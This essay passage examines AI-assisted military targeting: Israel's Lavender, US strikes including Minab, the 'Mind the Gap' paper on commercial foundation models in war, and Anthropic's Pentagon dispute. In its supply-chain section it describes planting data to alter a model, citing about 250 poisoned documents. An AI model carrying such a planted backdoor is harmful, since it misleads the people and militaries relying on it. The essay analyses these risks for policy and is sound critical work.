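Other critics focus more on the amount of work than on the reviewer's psychology. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argues that the volume of targets limits the judgement officers can bring to each one. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that speed erodes people's sense of moral responsibility for a killing. She and Neil Renic wrote that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". The computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock warn that software can automate harm to civilians even while a person remains formally in charge.

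Shereshevsky, whose experiment provides evidence against Khlaaf's position, has developed a version of the volume argument with Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem. The laws of war permit an army to attack enemy forces but do not require it to attack every lawful target. In the past, armies often held back because they could not find enough targets. Software that finds targets much faster removes that limit. Destruction could then grow enormously without any unlawful strikes, and better review would not prevent it because there would be no errors to catch. One of the remedies he and Shany consider is a presumption that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. He says this part of his work is theoretical.

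The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan reply that critics are looking at the wrong stage of the process. In their account, as the war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott describes it in *Expedient or Reckless?*, Lavender and the Gospel belong to "a very preliminary" part of targeting. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that the reviewers sometimes reject a target. The military also told the Washington Post, in remarks carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything reduced collateral damage, and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

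Elliott accepts that this is how the process was designed but doubts that it worked that way in October 2023. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that at most 50 lawyers worked in rotation. Elliott guesses from this that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and he finds careful review at that pace implausible.

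Elliott's figures are less damning than he suggests. Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have about 17 minutes for each, 50 times the reported 20 seconds. The military may also have checked many of those targets before the war, as he acknowledges. The 100 hours ended well before the army reportedly approved using Lavender's lists without further checks, so the calculation is weak evidence about Lavender.

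Cox, a former military lawyer, attacked Elliott's article in a comment beneath it. He said that the law does not require a lawyer to look at every target and that anonymous sources call for more caution. He had taken part in thousands of such reviews, he said, and several times his concerns had averted a strike that would have killed civilians. That is direct testimony that expert review can catch mistakes. But Cox was describing a late stage of the American war in Afghanistan, and he said that lawyers cannot always review every file in fighting on the scale of Gaza. His defence of the Israeli military therefore does not rebut the volume argument.

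Some scholars think permissive rules explain more than software does. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They cite the Washington Post but give no details. The two explanations are compatible, since a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate has little reason to require long reviews.

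The rules probably account for most of the deaths in any single strike, whether a person or a program picked the target. But the number of strikes also depends on how many junior militants an army can name. Nobody has shown how much less the Israeli military would have bombed without Lavender, and Shereshevsky treats this as an open question.

### Who answers for a strike

Finally, Khlaaf objects that human approval makes it unclear who is responsible. She told Democracy Now! that AI systems "are often used to launder accountability", since a commander can blame the software and its maker can blame the person who approved the strike.

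On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

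In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first says there is "no indication" that anyone used AI in targeting the strike, and then that the military has "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore described. Both statements can be true if nobody kept a record, but then the lack of any indication is not evidence that AI wasn't used.

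This looks more like a failure of record-keeping than a mystery about how AI works. The US agency that analyses satellite imagery has since said that it puts a standard label on intelligence products generated by AI. If such a label stayed with a target through to the strike file, investigators could answer the question. AI may also have helped to find the car and made no mistake. Al-Rawi was a bystander, and a strike on a correctly identified target could still have killed him.

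Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Khlaaf said in August that the cause was still unclear and might be faulty data or an output that the AI had fabricated.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal inquiry had pointed to faulty data, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the findings, since the investigators also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Ifeng's *Pentagon Investigators* (2026), a Chinese report on the same findings, adds that the US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite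 images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Some staff at Central Command had expected Palantir's Maven platform to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Kahn and colleagues call this form of automation bias an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has given no warning. They acknowledge that their experiment could not measure it, so the low rates of deference among the West Point cadets are not evidence about the kind of mistake that officials described at Minab.

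The inquiry also weakens Khlaaf's claim that nobody can trace errors in such systems, because officials apparently traced this one to a particular missing correction, but the public knows of it only through the press. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence. By 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and a United Nations mission had found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, that person approved the strike about seven years after American analysts noticed that the site had changed.

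## What does "Mind the Gap" argue about commercial AI models in war, and has it held up?

An army developed the Lavender software for its own use. Six months after the public learned of it, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) warned about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on very large data sets, and customers adapt them to many tasks. Meredith Whittaker, the third author, is president of the messaging service Signal.

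"Mind the Gap" argues that governments worried about AI and weapons had concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had therefore relied on thresholds for computing power and limits on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both controls miss intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the military work of finding and tracking targets. Commercial models contain personal data that could help with this work, and nobody can reliably remove it. Nobody can fully trace the models' supply chains either, which gives adversaries new ways to tamper with them. Governments may therefore have to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

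### Computing thresholds and biological weapons

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no existing model had reached that level, so the order exempted the models that armies were already using.

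That objection soon went out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. Developers seldom publish such figures, so any count of the models now above the threshold is an estimate. President Trump had already ended the federal rule by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number.

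"Mind the Gap" also objects that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, and this objection has held up better. OpenAI's Whisper, which can transcribe and translate Arabic speech, falls far below the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, yet a transcribed phone call can help to put someone on a target list. Still, the order's drafters wanted early warning of the most capable models, and missing smaller ones like Whisper does not mean the threshold fails at that.

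In October 2024, the Biden administration also issued a framework for AI in national security that called for risk and impact assessments. The government has since rescinded that too, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The gap in federal policy is probably wider now than when Khlaaf and colleagues described it.

"Mind the Gap" goes too far in calling limits on the release of model weights futile, on the grounds that outsiders can extract training data and parameters by querying a model. One of the works it cites, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is about extracting only part of a model, which does not provide a working copy. A rival can also train its own model to imitate the answers, but that takes more work than downloading the original.

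"Mind the Gap" calls the CBRN danger hypothetical. Khlaaf made a similar complaint in the PBS interview, saying that Anthropic overemphasises these weapons and should worry much more about targeting accuracy. "Hypothetical" was a reasonable description in 2024, because an exercise by the research organisation RAND, which the paper cites, had found that language models made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack. By July 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had each introduced stronger safeguards for a new model because they could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The safeguards were precautions, and neither company reported an attack.

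The complaint is also odd coming from a safety engineer, since nuclear engineers spend much of their time on accidents that have never happened at their plant. The argument is stronger on priorities, because people were already dying in air strikes planned with the help of AI.

### Personal data and the example of Lavender

Companies train foundation models partly on personal information they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues say this makes AI "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists". Their main precedent is Gaza, where the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? all relied on personal data.

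"Mind the Gap" concedes that none of the three systems is a foundation model. An intelligence officer who used Lavender told the Associated Press (AP) that its ratings draw on intercepted phone calls and a person's family tree, including whether his father is a known militant who served time (*US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the AP's investigation). The data the officer describes came from state surveillance, not from a commercial model. Lavender is therefore a precedent for turning personal data into a target list, but it is not evidence that commercial models contain data anyone could use for targeting.

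Researchers have extracted personal details from commercial models. But an enemy cannot easily choose whose details come out, and the details may be years old, so a data broker would probably be more useful.

Another of the paper's examples points to a more serious danger. Someone connected smart glasses to a face-search service, which found web pages about strangers, and a language model then worked out their names and jobs from those pages. The model did not need to have memorised anything about them. Just Security describes a similar risk in intelligence work. A model asked who is organising a protest could pick out someone whose messages never use the word "protest". It could also identify a person whose name an agency had masked in its reports.

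Removing personal data from training sets would do little about either use. Removing it after training is also difficult. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which trying to make a model "unlearn" a piece of data allowed an attacker to reconstruct it. That research dealt with simple models, so it is weaker evidence about large commercial ones.

### Supply chains and the five recommendations

Military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a documented record of where each part of a system, including its data, came from and how it was made. Commercial models lack this record because companies gather much of their data from the open web and pay large numbers of people to label data and rate answers. Any of these workers, or anyone who publishes a web page, could in principle plant something that changes how a model behaves. In 2023 the US Navy's chief information officer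 advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

Later research has strengthened this part of the paper. Khlaaf told PBS that, by Anthropic's own account, about 250 planted documents are enough to change a model's behaviour. That number is strikingly low, although the experiment tested a harmless change in models much smaller than today's commercial ones.

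The paper ends with five considerations for policymakers:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk.
2. Require traceability for any AI in military use.
3. Assess whether armies can build their own foundation models without commercial sources, and whether these would be more accurate and protect intelligence better.
4. Restrict the flow of citizens' sensitive data, and extend the restrictions to models trained on it.
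5. Protect human rights by limiting the purposes for which intelligence agencies can obtain and use personal data, including data from brokers that would otherwise require a warrant.

Most of this protects a country's own citizens from foreign adversaries. It would do little to protect a man in Gaza whose calls the Israeli military intercepts, even though Gaza is the paper's leading example.

Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that models built only for the military would still make errors and could still leak data through their answers. But separating military models from commercial ones would improve security and provide a clearer record of what went into them.

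Keeping commercial models out of every military system would also mean giving up a lot to prevent errors in targeting. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that the debate's fixation on targeting overlooks other military uses, such as logistics and planning, which may need different safeguards. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) offers a separate reason to keep commercial models out, arguing that civilian and military AI should run on separate infrastructure because a data centre that serves both may lose its legal protection as a civilian site. During the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

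### Commercial models in the Israeli military

Armies were already adopting commercial models when the paper came out. In November 2024, The Intercept (2024) reported on Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model that Scale AI had adapted for military use and advertised with an air strike scenario.

Evidence from an actual war followed in February 2025. In the AP article *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the 7 October attack. The AP gave no starting figure, so the increase may look so large partly because earlier use was small.

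An intelligence officer said the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages collected through mass surveillance. Azure could also find passages in which people gave each other directions, and officers could cross-check the results with the military's own targeting systems. This ISTAR work was under way months before "Mind the Gap" appeared, so Khlaaf and her colleagues were right that policy was overlooking a real use.

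The personal data again came from Israeli surveillance, and the commercial tools helped process it. If transcripts of intercepted calls contribute to Lavender's ratings, an error in a transcript could raise a man's score even though Lavender is not a commercial model.

The AP story, as it ran in Fortune and the Irish Examiner, quotes an officer who had seen targeting mistakes caused by machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. He also said the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. Neither version of the story includes Khlaaf's example of the mistranslated "payment".

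Khlaaf blames large language models for the "payment" error. The AP's data showed heavy use of translation tools as well as OpenAI models but didn't specify which models, so an older kind of translation software could have caused the error. No one has published a count of wrong translations, and the examples cannot show how common such errors were.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied the Israeli military with AI services, including translation, but denied that they had been used to harm people in Gaza. The company declined to answer questions about how its models had helped sort the intelligence behind air strikes, according to The Boston Globe (*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

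### Claude and the Pentagon

In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven platform. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, summarising a Euractiv report from April 2026, describes Claude as the interface that lets officers question Maven in ordinary English. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the military uses Claude to make targeting recommendations. The accounts are compatible, but an interface could do anything from summarising a file to ranking targets, and those tasks would need very different tests.

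Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. That is far fewer than the software could process, but Manson says the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to check it.

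Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment to Euractiv on how well Maven performed. The best support for Khlaaf's doubts comes from Anthropic. One of its officials said the company's chief worry was that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists, Defense One (2026) reported in March. Anthropic also could not tell how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had been used to help plan the American raid into Venezuela on 3 January. Khlaaf dismisses the company's position as "safety theater", but its officials had much the same concern about validation as she does.

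Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon was over a different issue, its contract terms, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The company refused to relax them, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI stepped in within hours, according to Gupta. By early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks.

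The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one in a parallel case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

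The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" objection differed from the warning in "Mind the Gap". Khlaaf and her colleagues feared that unknown people could tamper with a model. The appeals court pointed to restrictions that Anthropic had deliberately built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In both cases, an army depends on a model whose behaviour outsiders shape. The Pentagon responded by signing up more commercial suppliers, which takes it further from the separation that the paper recommends.

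### How accurate are the models?

Khlaaf told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of AI in warfare is 30 to 60 per cent. In a statement on AI Now's website, she says generative AI fabricates outputs, "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". She names no source for either figure.

The range of 30 to 60 per cent most likely comes from figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 about Maven's image recognition, which it closely matches. York (2024) relayed those figures for the Kyiv Independent in *NYT*. Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* gives a similar Bloomberg figure for desert terrain. Khlaaf's US Air Force example comes from a test that Defense One covered in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 per cent in that title was the program's confidence in its own answers.

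| Task | Result | Type of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying a tank | Soldiers 84 per cent, Maven about 60 per cent | Image recognition |
| Identifying a tank in snow | Maven about 30 per cent | Image recognition |
| Detection in desert terrain | Maven sometimes below 30 per cent | Image recognition |
| Recognising missiles in an Air Force test | 25 per cent | Image recognition |

None of these results measures a language model. They are also in tension with Khlaaf's claim in the PBS interview that commercial models are much less accurate than those built for a military purpose, because the failures she cites came from military programmes. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes other early failures in Maven but says they do not represent today's algorithms.

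A language model's accuracy varies by task, so it may translate a simple message well but plan an air strike badly. In a US Air Force exercise reported by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, though not all of them would have worked. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans.

"Mind the Gap" also states that deep neural networks, the technology behind foundation models, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". Khlaaf later softened this to "unlikely". The original claim no longer holds. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

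Models can still be unreliable. Just Security notes that a model may give substantially different answers to the same question.

A model's success in mathematics is also a poor guide to its performance in targeting. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a commander can sometimes check whether a building is a military facility, but predictions about people are harder to test. As Just Security points out, if a model marks someone as a threat and that person never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have prevented the attack.
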